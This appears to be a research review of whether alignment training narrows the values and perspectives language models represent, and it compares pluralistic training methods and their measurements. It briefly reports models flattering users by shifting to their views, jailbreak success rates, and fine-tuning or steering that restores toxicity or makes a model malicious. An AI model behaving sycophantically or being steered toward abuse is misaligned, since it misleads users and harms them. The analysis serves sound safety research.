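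Researchers have mostly asked whether models encode moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that they do. The paper uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic types such as care, loyalty and authority. It finds that these types correspond to separate directions in a model's activations, and that the directions emerge during pretraining. Pushing the activations along one of them changes the model's moral judgements. If the directions come from pretraining, researchers could check whether alignment rotates or weakens them, but no one appears to have published that comparison for moral or cultural views.

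The existing moral probes might not answer the question even if someone ran them on both versions of a model. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains its probes to tell sentences about a moral concern from matched neutral sentences. A loyalty probe trained this way detects whether a sentence is about loyalty. "You owe your parents everything" and "You owe your parents nothing" would probably both activate it, and a model could still encode the subject perfectly after it stopped distinguishing the two opinions.

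## Does good behaviour require fewer perspectives, or more?

Post-training seems to leave many of a model's concepts in place, but that doesn't settle whether it should. Perhaps a model can behave well only if it loses some perspectives, in which case even better training methods would narrow the range it represents. Or perhaps it needs to keep those perspectives, because a model that can't recognise a harmful outlook may have trouble avoiding it.

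### Why alignment might have to narrow a model

Suppose the daughter's parents start getting calls from a man who claims to work for their bank. He believes that old people's savings belong to whoever is clever enough to take them. This is a perspective, and some people live by it, but nobody wants an assistant to help him write his script. One argument for a conflict generalises from cases like this:

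1. A harmless model must almost never express certain outlooks.
2. If a model can express an outlook at all, some prompt will bring it out, so the only reliable safeguard is to make the outlook very hard to elicit.
3. An outlook that no prompt can elicit is as good as gone.

A harmless model therefore has fewer perspectives than a harmful one. Steerability worsens the conflict, because a model that can faithfully adopt every view can also adopt the caller's.

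A similar argument is that honesty requires fewer perspectives. Whether a fall is more dangerous at 78 than at 40 has a correct answer, and a model that gives the wrong one a tenth of the time is worse because of that variety. But this argument applies only to questions with a correct answer. On a contested question, an honest model should say that reasonable people disagree, which requires it to represent more perspectives.

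Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a model can appear varied and still fail at this. An agreeable model tells the daughter to move if she hints that she feels she owes her parents everything, and tells another user to stay if he hints at the opposite. The answers vary across users, but each user hears only their own opinion. In the paper's small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's view on contested questions and often changed position without a good reason.

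The last argument for a conflict applies even if every outlook is harmless. It depends on a model's values being connected, so that training one unintentionally changes others. For example, a developer who trains a model to care more about security might also make it more traditional about families.

### Does changing one value move the others?

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, tried to measure these side effects. They started with Schwartz's theory of basic values, a widely used scheme in psychology, and divided its ten broad values, such as security, tradition and hedonism, into 56 narrower ones. They then generated 264 everyday scenes from 12 countries. For each scene and narrow value, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 29,568 actions. A model rated the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention,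 and they used the ratings to score the model on each of the ten broad values in each scene.

The main intervention was a prompt with two, four or eight examples. It steered four models towards security or away from power, stimulation or hedonism. The gain is the average change in the target value, on a scale from −1 to 1. To measure the "tax", Chen and Shen correlated the changes in every pair of values across scenes and put the correlations in a table, R:

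nVAT = ‖R‖ / √10

Here ‖R‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared correlations. The score is supposed to be low if values move independently and high if they move together. These are some of the results with eight examples:

| Model | Value steered | Gain | nVAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Away from stimulation | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Towards security | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | Away from stimulation | 0.56 | 0.12 |
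| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Away from hedonism | 0.83 | 0.13 |

The tax was nearly the same whether steering worked very well, barely worked or moved the model the wrong way. Across all 48 combinations of model, value and number of examples, it stayed between 0.09 and 0.15, while the gain ranged from −0.18 to 0.83. Similar gains can come with different taxes, as Chen and Shen emphasise, but the differences are small and mostly between models. If pushing harder on one value also shifted the others more, one would expect the tax to rise with the gain.

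The formula as printed can't produce these numbers. Every value correlates perfectly with itself, so the ten self-correlations alone would make the score at least 1. If Chen and Shen left them out, a score of 0.12 means the typical correlation between two different values was only 0.04. They don't state in the main text what score to expect if the values varied independently.

Correlation is also an odd measure of damage. If steering towards security lowered a model's support for tradition by about the same amount in every scene, that would be a serious side effect, but the changes in the two values might not correlate at all. Chen and Shen define a measure of how far other values move on average per unit of gain, which comes closer to measuring damage, but they report the correlations in their main table.

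They also trained Qwen3-4B with SFT and DPO to give less weight to power, and reported that DPO's tax rose more steeply for a similar gain. Conformity, tradition and security had the highest taxes across their experiments. Schwartz's theory places honouring one's parents under conformity, so advice to the daughter may be relatively exposed to the tax. But the paper's evidence that a high tax brings risk is circular, because it compares the "amplification" of high-tax and low-tax values using a score that is the tax itself.

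Training a model on one value can also improve another. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on human ratings of toxicity also became more emotionally aware. Training on emotional awareness alone lowered toxicity by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on both kinds of rating together lowered toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 for toxicity training alone, while emotional awareness was about the same in both cases.

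### Does listening to more people make a model less safe?

In their main experiments, Ali and colleagues tested whether developers have to choose between including more people's views and making a model safe. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge answers that an uncensored model had given to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypes and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. People who saw the same answer disagreed about it in 85 per cent of cases.

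Some of this disagreement was between groups. According to the abstract, men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82. If 40 per cent of women called an answer toxic, about 35 per cent of men would.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings, varying only the method for handling disagreement among raters. GPT-4o mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers.

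| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a safety signal and that including more views makes models safer. But their results may have a more mundane explanation. With about three raters per answer and a five-point scale, there was often no most common rating, and the researchers broke ties at random. That would explain why majority voting did little better than keeping a single person's rating. Keeping only unanimous cases also left far fewer examples to train on.

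The experiment is evidence against the idea that a developer has to discard dissent to get a harmless model. It doesn't show that minority views in particular made the models safer, because averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping every one. Averaging does well even if all disagreement is random error, since errors partly cancel out.

The comparisons between groups fit that conclusion less well. Models that learned from women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models that learned from men's. Models that learned from liberals showed more emotional awareness than those that learned from conservatives, and models that learned from white participants showed more than those that learned from black participants. Both differences were just under 0.05. By GPT-4o mini's standard, it therefore matters a little whom a developer includes. But that standard is one view of what toxicity and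 emotional awareness are, and the study validated it with two experts and 50 answers.

More views in the training data also don't guarantee more views in the model. A model can learn from many people who disagree and still end up with a single, inoffensive way of answering. The study measured how toxic the answers were, not how much they varied.

### Does a model need to know harm to avoid it?

One argument that good behaviour needs more perspectives is that a model must represent harm to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues tested a version of this argument in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) by deliberately training models on toxic text.

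They began with tiny networks that had to represent 12 features in only four dimensions, so the features had to share space. They measured how entangled a feature was by its largest overlap with any other:

E_i = max_j |v_i · v_j|

where v_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and j runs over the other features. An entanglement of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as one of them. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples of them made them less so. This suggests a problem with filtering toxic text out of training data. If a model rarely sees such text, its direction for toxicity may overlap with unrelated concepts, and suppressing one will disturb the others.

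To test this in language models, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B from scratch. Every version got the same amount of filtered web text, plus between 0 and 25 per cent text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with the most 4chan text than in the one with none, and more of its attention heads (components that move information between words) detected toxicity very well.

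They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for continuations of ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups. Steering here means shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity.

| Method | Filtered text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
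| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text started out more toxic than the one trained without it, but was less toxic after every detoxification method the researchers tried. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering did little harm and worked far better on the 4chan model. The benefit of steering peaked when 4chan text made up about 10 per cent of the training data.

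Exposure to toxic text didn't make the model much easier to attack either. Prompts optimised to break its safeguards succeeded 82 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the clean model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 38.5 and 46 per cent respectively.

This is good evidence that a model can represent harmful speech better while producing less of it. However, the evidence comes from a small model and a single concept. 4chan text is also more informal and argumentative than filtered web text, so some of the benefit may come from those differences rather than from its toxicity.

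If subtracting a clean direction for toxicity makes a model politer, adding it would probably make the model more abusive, and anyone with access to the weights could do this.

### Sharing concepts and keeping them apart

A further argument for complementarity concerns how a model learns what people value. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, analyse inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. They argue that people choose according to how they understand a situation, so a system that understands it differently may attribute the wrong values to them.

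Suppose the daughter drives five hours to her parents' house every Friday, spends the weekend doing their laundry and drives back. A system with no concept of duty has to explain this with other concepts, so it might conclude that she enjoys long drives and suggest a nicer route. More examples wouldn't help, because they would only show the same trip. Rane and colleagues propose that the system infer a person's concepts and values together. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to AI systems generally, drawing on philosophy and cognitive science.

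Nobody appears to have tested the argument on the post-training of a language model. By itself, it gives a reason for a model to have the right concepts, which may or may not be many. It supports variety only if people have different concepts. This is plausible, since Marti and colleagues found that people differ in what they mean even by common nouns. But a model that learned only from one group of contractors would need only that group's concepts to learn their values.

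A model may also have the right concepts but confuse them. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar and high prices. They took 17 actions, from very wrong to very virtuous, and wrote each with four levels of grammatical error. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but the correlation for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.46. When rating grammar from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about spending one's retirement savings on clean water.

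The confusion was mostly in one direction, with morality affecting other judgements but not the reverse. Qwen's moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly and hardly depended on grammar. Several models, including Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano, showed little or no confusion about grammar.

To test prices, the researchers added an object to each scene, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5 7B's economic ratings followed the morality of the scene much more closely than the object's price. This result is harder to interpret because the prompt asked for the economic value of each sentence, so a model might reasonably have valued the donated kidney rather than the watch. The researchers also didn't collect human answers to the same question.

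Cho and colleagues also found a direction for morality in the models' activations and reversed each activation's component along it. In some middle layers, this made the ratings of grammar and price more accurate, so the moral signal had been interfering with them. However, removing the component instead of reversing it did not give reliable results.

This overlap supports the argument for complementarity, because a model that conflates different kinds of good needs sharper distinctions to judge well. It also gives some support to the worry that training on one value changes others, since a change along the moral direction could alter judgements unrelated to morality. But Cho and colleagues found the overlap in both base and instruction-tuned models, so post-training may not have caused it. The overlap is also between subjects of judgement (grammar, price and morality) rather than rival views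 of how to live.

### Representing, voicing and acting

A model can represent the caller's outlook, voice it, or act on it, but the arguments on both sides treat all three as having a perspective. It represents the outlook if its activations distinguish a scheme to get at somebody's savings from an honest offer. It voices the outlook if it writes the caller's dialogue for a crime novel, or tells the daughter what he is likely to say next. It acts on the outlook if it helps him take her parents' money while managing their email.

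Harmlessness mainly concerns what a model does. An assistant that reads the parents' email should represent the caller's outlook well, or it will mistake his messages for the bank's. Often it should voice that outlook too, because a warning that imitates the caller is more useful than a vague one. The premise that a harmless model must almost never express certain outlooks is therefore too broad. It holds when the text itself does the harm, as with a finished script addressed to the parents. In those cases, alignment does have to remove something a base model would write.

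A model can make use of an outlook even if no prompt can elicit it. Whether the outlook is absent or blocked doesn't matter to someone who wants the model to argue for it. But it matters a great deal to the parents, because a model that will never speak for the caller can still use what it knows about him to catch him.

Honesty restricts what a model asserts, but not what it represents or voices. To correct someone who thinks falls are no more dangerous at 78 than at a younger age, a model has to represent that mistaken belief. It can also write a stubborn father who denies the danger, without itself asserting that he is right.

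Developers don't have to make a model steerable to every view, including harmful ones. Steerable pluralism, as Sorensen and colleagues define it, leaves open which attributes a model should adopt, so a developer can include filial duty and leave out fraud. But training may not be that precise. Dierking and colleagues' models learned one side of a value from subjects other than family, then resisted the other side on family questions too. Training against a bad outlook could therefore plausibly weaken similar but acceptable ones. How much it does so depends on the examples and has to be tested. Training a model to refuse the caller needn't conflict with training it to argue for strict filial duty when asked.

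The case for complementarity is also limited, because representing harm may be necessary for avoiding it but isn't sufficient. A good con man understands his victims, and the model trained on 4chan data was the more toxic one until the researchers intervened. A model may also need to recognise a view without needing to argue for it. Complementarity is therefore a reason to give models a rich set of representations, but it doesn't settle how much of what they represent they should express to users.

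There is still one argument for removing representations, which is that a model may later start acting on what it now only represents. Researchers restored the toxicity that DPO had suppressed in GPT-2, and narrow fine-tuning made GPT-4o malicious by strengthening a persona that seems to come from pretraining. The danger is greatest when a developer releases the weights, since it then can't control what others train the model to do. Removal may well be justified for instructions to make a weapon, because few users need them. But removing an outlook like the caller's would also remove the model's ability to recognise him.

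## Can training improve alignment and keep variety?

If a model can behave well without giving up legitimate views, some training method should be able to improve the model while keeping those views available. A convincing test of such a method has to measure quality and safety as well as variety.

### Weighting variety separately

Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, splits the KL penalty into two parts:

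KL(π ‖ π_ref) = C(π) − H(π)

H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) log π(y) is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. C(π) = −Σ_y π(y) log π_ref(y) is high when the model gives answers that were unlikely under the starting model. The method gives each part its own coefficient and maximises

E[r(y)] + δ H(π) − β C(π)

The paper writes α for δ. If δ equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. The optimum is

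π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/δ) exp(r(y)/δ)

For the earlier example, in which raters prefer one answer to the other 60 to 40, the table shows how often an optimally trained model would recommend moving, depending on how often the starting model did.

| Coefficients | Start at 50% | Start at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| β = δ = 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 98% | 37% |
| β = δ = 1 (ordinary RLHF) | 60% | 1.5% |
| β = 0.1, δ = 0.2 | 88% | 43% |
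| β = 0.1, δ = 1 | 60% | 49% |

Splitting the penalty helps only when the starting model is lopsided, since a larger β can achieve the same result with a balanced one. With δ at 1, lowering β moves the result towards the raters' 60 per cent but never past it, so the developer no longer needs luck to find a β that suits every question.

However, the exponent β/δ also flattens the difference between good and bad text. At β = 0.1 and δ = 1, a text that was a million times less likely than another under the starting model becomes only four times less likely, so any further preference between them has to come from the reward. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that quality falls when δ is large and that intermediate settings work best. In their mathematics experiments, δ was 0.11 or 0.12. At those values the optimal model would still recommend moving 97 or 98 per cent of the time, so proportional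 representation remains a theoretical result.

The experiments tested the method on small Mistral models, using a version of the objective that works like DPO, and mainly compared it with ordinary DPO at higher temperatures. Temperature acts on every word, whereas Soft Preference Learning makes the probabilities of whole answers more even while keeping their ranking. On nine combinations of a quality measure with a diversity measure, it did at least as well as raising the temperature, and on six it beat all the other sampling methods too. The gain in variety therefore holds at matched quality. The method made the trade-off milder, but more variety still eventually lowered quality.

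On two multiple-choice tests, models with δ slightly above β were more accurate than the DPO model. They were also better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities were a better guide to whether they were right.

These experiments measured safety only indirectly, through one of the quality measures: the average score from a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, whose preferences cover helpfulness and harmlessness together. Nobody checked the varied answers for honesty. In a test on political statements, a sample answer from the more varied model supports its opinion with a quotation attributed to Frantz Fanon. The quotation appears to be invented, though the answer gives a page number for it. Ordinary DPO models may invent quotations just as often.

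### Setting the mix in advance

Dierking and colleagues, whose one-sided training had made models hard to steer, propose that developers state how often each perspective should appear. If p(s) is the share of the model's answers that express perspective s, and q(s) is the target share, their objective is

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ KL(p ‖ q)

where λ sets how strongly the target counts. (The paper uses the inverses of β and λ.) The optimal shares are a compromise between the target and the shares that ordinary RLHF would produce:

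p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−a) q(s)^a, with a = λ/(β + λ)

Within each perspective, answers keep the proportions that RLHF would give them. The model can therefore still learn the clearest and kindest way to advise the daughter to move, while the target keeps the share of answers that advise her to stay from falling.

If the model starts evenly split, with β = 0.1 and a 60 to 40 target, the optimal model recommends moving 90 per cent of the time at λ = 0.1 and 68 per cent at λ = 1. When λ is fixed at 1, that share can't exceed 69 per cent, no matter how weak the KL penalty is.

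The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses two AI judges. One decides whether a prompt bears on the value in question, and the other rates each answer on a seven-point scale between two opposing stances. To avoid sampling many answers to every prompt, the method pools the ratings across all relevant prompts and compares their distribution with the target. This weakens the guarantee considerably, because a model could match the target overall even if its answers advised every daughter with ageing parents to stay and recommended loyalty to the group on questions about work.

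The targets in the experiments also gave no weight to the middle of the scale, which the judge uses for answers that are neutral or take both sides seriously. Training towards such a target discourages the balanced reply that Overton pluralism requires.

Dierking and colleagues report two preliminary runs on a version of Llama 3 8B. In the first, they rewarded answers at one end of a cultural dimension, roughly competition over cooperation, and set a target mix for answers about hierarchy. The share of rewarded answers rose from 43 to 97 per cent, and the KL divergence between the model's answers about hierarchy and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the share of rewarded answers rose from 82 to 91 per cent, and the divergence on a different dimension fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The second run did less well partly because many questions involved both dimensions, so the reward and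 the target conflicted.

These runs show that a model can collapse on one value and stay mixed on another. The reward stood for a cultural leaning, so the runs don't show whether helpfulness or harmlessness can rise while the model's values stay mixed. A developer would also have to name every dimension worth protecting, since any dimension without a target still collapses. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method preserves steerability, whose loss worried them most.

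### Training on people who disagree

SFT need not narrow a model either, if its examples vary. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks with many valid outputs each, such as survey answers, poems in a given form and draws from a random distribution. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists, in random order, several outputs from the same source, such as one person's answers to a questionnaire. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it.

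For the first output, the model has only the description, so it gets the lowest average loss by giving each answer its actual frequency. Suppose 60 per cent of the group described would tell the daughter to move. A model that gives this answer a probability of 60 per cent has an average loss of 0.67, whereas one that gives it 98 per cent has an average loss of 1.58. For later outputs, the model does better by adjusting to the individual. After two answers that put family before career, it should raise the probability of a third such answer. The developers make only one pass through the data, because a model that saw the same answers repeatedly could start memorising them.

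Before testing their method, Sorensen and colleagues measured how ordinary post-training had affected the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. On tasks that require steering, post-training lowered accuracy significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 and lowered it in 2. So the released models could still learn from examples in the prompt when a question had one right answer.

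On tasks from sources it hadn't seen in training, a Spectrum-Tuned model usually did about as well as its base model. Its multiple-choice accuracy was the same in 10 of 15 comparisons, better in 3 and worse in 2, and its loss was lower in 14. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B on predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey:

| Model | Accuracy | Loss | Typical probability of the person's real answer |
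|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.1% | 1.50 | 22% |
| Instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 4.10 | under 2% |
| Spectrum-Tuned | 42.6% | 1.36 | 26% |

The last column converts the loss into a geometric mean. The instruction-tuned model's best guess was nearly as good as the others', but it left very little probability for the answers it didn't favour. (Some of its probability may also have gone to text that wasn't one of the options.)

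This is good evidence that post-training doesn't have to reduce steerability. It is weaker evidence about value alignment, because Spectrum Tuning starts from the base model, uses data for fitting distributions instead of the usual chat examples, and isn't designed to make the model helpful, honest or harmless. The tuned Gemma model was also worse than the instruction-tuned one at predicting which chatbot answers a given person would prefer (38.6 against 44.6 per cent), a task close to what assistants are normally trained for.

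### Rewarding answers that differ

The best candidate for a gain on both counts is DARLING, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested on two Llama models. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier decides which of them mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is then

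r_DARLING(y_i) = r(y_i) × D_i

where D_i is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

Suppose six of the eight answers recommend that the daughter move and two recommend that she stay. The rewards are 1.41 for moving and 1 for staying, a gap that matches a 60 to 40 preference. Each answer that recommends moving differs from two of the other seven, so its adjusted reward is 1.41 × 2/7, or 0.40. Each answer that recommends staying differs from six, so its adjusted reward is 1 × 6/7, or 0.86. Training now favours the minority's answer. In a large group, and ignoring the KL penalty, the two adjusted rewards are equal when about 59 per cent of answers recommend moving.

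This is close to the raters' 60 per cent only by coincidence. Their preferences determine only the gap between the rewards, and with rewards of 10.41 and 10 the balance would be at 51 per cent. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference in ordinary RLHF, but it does in DARLING, which multiplies rewards. DARLING therefore keeps the model giving both answers, but not in proportion to anyone's opinions.

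The baseline was GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward for quality alone. AlpacaEval is a set of general requests, and GPT-4o judged the responses. NoveltyBench counts how many of a model's answers to the same prompt are distinct.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| with GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| with DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
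| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| with GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| with DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Both DARLING models beat their GRPO counterparts on quality and variety. The advantage held at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, so it doesn't come from a temperature setting that trades quality for variety. Li and colleagues think the diversity reward improves quality by making the model explore more during training. On competition mathematics, where the reward came from checking the answer, DARLING improved both first-attempt accuracy and the chance of at least one correct answer in many attempts.

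The count of distinct answers on NoveltyBench is partly circular, because the benchmark's classifier and the one in the training reward were trained on the same human judgements. The benchmark therefore comes close to measuring the reward itself. A creative-writing test scored by another company's model has less of this problem. On that test, the 8B model was rated 905 after DARLING and 659 after GRPO.

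Some of the variety may also be unwelcome. In one NoveltyBench prompt, the user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need to hear the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. The DARLING model named three different shops in four answers, but it ignored part of the instruction by attaching a long justification to each.

I would still be surprised if all of this gain disappeared under a better measure. If some of it remains, training can improve quality, as judges score it, without reducing variety. The results don't show whether the same is true of value alignment, because the main benchmarks cover general requests, creative writing and mathematics, and none of these tests harmlessness or honesty. Apparently nobody has checked whether the new variety includes answers that earlier safety training had suppressed.

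Nobody seems to have examined the activations of models trained with DARLING or the other methods either. The 70B result gives a hint about what that model already represented. The model ended with more distinct answers than it started with, although it had learned only from scores on its own answers and not from new text by other writers, so most of those ideas were probably within its reach before training.

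### Several views in one answer

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trains models to include varied perspectives in a single reply. The models first list perspectives on a situation and then summarise them for the user. A small similarity model compares the list with a set of reference perspectives and matches each reference with at most one item. The reward gives up to 1.5 points for the share of references covered, 0.3 for avoiding repetition within the list and 0.2 for the format.

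The 60 to 40 preference no longer affects the reward. A reply that presents the cases for both moving and staying gets the full coverage score, and a view held by one person in a hundred counts as much as the majority's. The method does not increase variety between answers.

On test questions from the same collection, a trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 46.7 for how well its answers covered the references. Before training, it scored 27.2 when asked explicitly for several perspectives. OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-20B scored 34.0, and the paper's claim that a small model beat a large one by 37.4 per cent comes from this comparison. On OP-Bench, a benchmark from outside the collection, GPT-OSS-20B scored higher than the trained model, 0.421 to 0.359. Training still raised the smaller model's score there, from 0.326, but by 10 per cent instead of 72. The trained models had learned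 the wording and format of the references, which probably explains much of the larger gain on the collection's own questions.

Quality didn't fall, at least according to GPT-5.4, which rated answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The small model's average rating rose from 4.14 to 4.54. These ratings cover part of helpfulness and honesty, but not harmlessness.

Fu and colleagues also tried changing the weight on avoiding repetition. On the easiest questions, raising it to equal the weight on coverage increased the uniqueness score from 97.7 to 99.0 per cent but lowered the coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7. Training the model to vary its answers more had moved them away from what people actually think. With no weight on repetition, the model produced ever longer lists, because these earned more points for coverage.

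### When variety does harm

All of these methods face the objection that variety is good on some prompts and bad on others. It helps a user who wants five titles for a story, but not one who asks for the dose of a medicine. The mathematics results for Soft Preference Learning (δ = 0.11, β = 0.1) show the drawback of using the same setting for every prompt.

| GSM8K problems | DPO, 1 attempt | Soft, 1 attempt | DPO, 128 attempts | Soft, 128 attempts |
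|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

DPO gives better results at every level of difficulty when a user asks only once. The more varied model does better only on hard problems, and only if something can pick out a correct answer from many attempts. Its average success rate is lower even there, but over many attempts a small chance on every problem leads to more solved problems than a larger chance on a few. For example, a model that solves one problem 2 per cent of the time and another never can expect to solve 46 per cent of the two with 128 attempts at each. A model with a 0.8 per cent chance on both can expect to solve 64 per cent.

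Even on the hard problems, changing the sampling settings could provide most of this benefit without retraining. Raising the DPO model's temperature to 1.1 increased its score over 128 attempts from 48.8 to 54.1 per cent. With a sampling method that excludes very unlikely words, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems, but Soft Preference Learning did best on a harder set.

DARLING's multiplication offers some protection, since a wrong answer to a mathematics problem has a reward of zero, which stays zero however different the answer is. But a reward model rarely gives a false answer exactly zero. Suppose it gives 3 to the answer that falls are more dangerous at 78 than at 40, and 1 to the answer that they aren't. By the same calculation as before, the rewards balance when a quarter of the answers are false. The paper reports no such failure, and a KL penalty or a better reward model would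 reduce that share, but the method still creates an incentive to give some false answers.

Stance-distribution matching is more selective, because it applies the target only where a judge finds that a prompt engages the chosen value. The judge checks whether people at the two ends of the scale would answer differently, not whether both answers are reasonable. People who disagree about values often disagree about facts as well, and on those questions a fixed mix would make the model state a falsehood in a set share of its answers.

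### Who chooses the mix?

A developer who uses a target has to specify the numbers, which is hard for a question like the daughter's. Contractors in one country may favor moving by 60 to 40, while her own community favors it by 90 to 10. Dierking and colleagues set targets for their experiment and leave the question of how to choose them to future work.

At δ = 1 and with an even-handed starting model, Soft Preference Learning reproduces the raters' own shares, so whoever hires the raters chooses the mix. Spectrum Tuning lets a prompt specify the population, which suits a researcher simulating a survey better than a daughter who wants advice. In DARLING, the classifier partly determines the mix. If it treats two arguments for staying as different answers, the model can get a high diversity score without recommending that she move.

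In the Overton method, the reference list determines which views training rewards. Fu and colleagues call the references human perspectives, but a language model wrote them and people then reviewed them. The researchers acknowledge that the data may lean towards the values of majority groups. If the list left out strict filial duty, training would not reward the new model for including it, and could even penalise it indirectly by rewarding responses that use their space for other views. A numerical target is at least explicit, so people outside the company could object to it if the developer published it.

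## What evidence would tell a real trade-off from an artefact?

Methods that improve both quality and variety don't explain why ordinary aligned models give less varied answers. Suppose a base model advises the daughter to stay where she is 60 per cent of the time, and the aligned version does so 98 per cent of the time. At least six explanations fit that result, and researchers can tell them apart only by taking several other measurements of the same models.

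### Six explanations for the same narrow answers

The model may have lost its representation of the missing view. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) hypothesizes that this could happen because pretraining leaves only a narrow part of the activation space free for fine-tuning, which forces the model to discard less prominent cultural information. The representation may instead survive, but ordinary instructions no longer bring it out. Or the model may still argue for the view as well as before when asked, and only its default has shifted.

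The loss of diversity may also be smaller than it looks. Training may have removed only bad answers, or the metric or the sampling settings may have created the difference. Even a real loss may come from a part of post-training unrelated to values.

The table compares a model after value training with the same model just before it.

| Explanation | Default answers | Answers from a requested view | Recognition of the view | Probes | Brief retraining |
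|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation lost | Fewer views | Poor | Poor | Weaker | As slow as in a model that never had the view |
| Hard to elicit | Fewer views | Poor or half-hearted | Good or poor | Unchanged | Fast recovery |
| Default shifted | Fewer views | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Not needed |
| Errors removed | Fewer bad answers, same views among good ones | Unchanged or better | Unchanged or better | Unchanged | Not needed |
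| Metric or sampling | Same views under matched conditions | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Not needed |
| Other post-training | Fewer views, with or without value training | Same with or without value training | Same with or without value training | Same with or without value training | Same with or without value training |

Recognition is a weak test because a model that habitually chooses one side can do the same when it answers the recognition question. Only probes and retraining can distinguish a lost representation from one that is hard to elicit.

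Several explanations can be true at once. A model might still give a view based on filial duty when asked, but lose a rare religious doctrine altogether. Other post-training could also be responsible under any of the other explanations, because it concerns the cause of a loss rather than its depth.

### One starting point, three kinds of preference

To isolate the cause, researchers could put one base model through one SFT stage, then train copies of the result that differ only in the preferences they learn. Existing models are a poor substitute because even the Olmo 3 lineages differ in their teachers, answer formats and preference pairs.

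Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, have already built much of what such a test needs. They used a language model to remove from the Tülu 3 SFT data every example relevant to any of 66 values in Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company's models should behave. They trained four base models on 19,748 of the remaining examples, then used DPO to train separate copies on 49 of the values, with 4,000 preference pairs per value. They measured how training on one value changed a model's adherence to others, but they did not measure how varied its answers were.

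A test of variety should use SFT answers from many writers who disagree. If SFT narrows the model as much as it narrowed Olmo 3 Think, preference training will have little variety left to remove, and all the copies will look much the same.

The copies can then learn from identical text. For each prompt, researchers would prepare two answers that differ in honesty or harmlessness, and a coin toss would decide which of the two gets headings. One branch learns to prefer the more honest or harmless answer, and another learns to prefer the answer with headings. In the no-preference branch, a second coin toss decides which answer counts as better. The value labels and the formatting labels agree only half the time, so neither branch learns the other's preference. (Helpfulness is too hard to separate from formatting to be included.)

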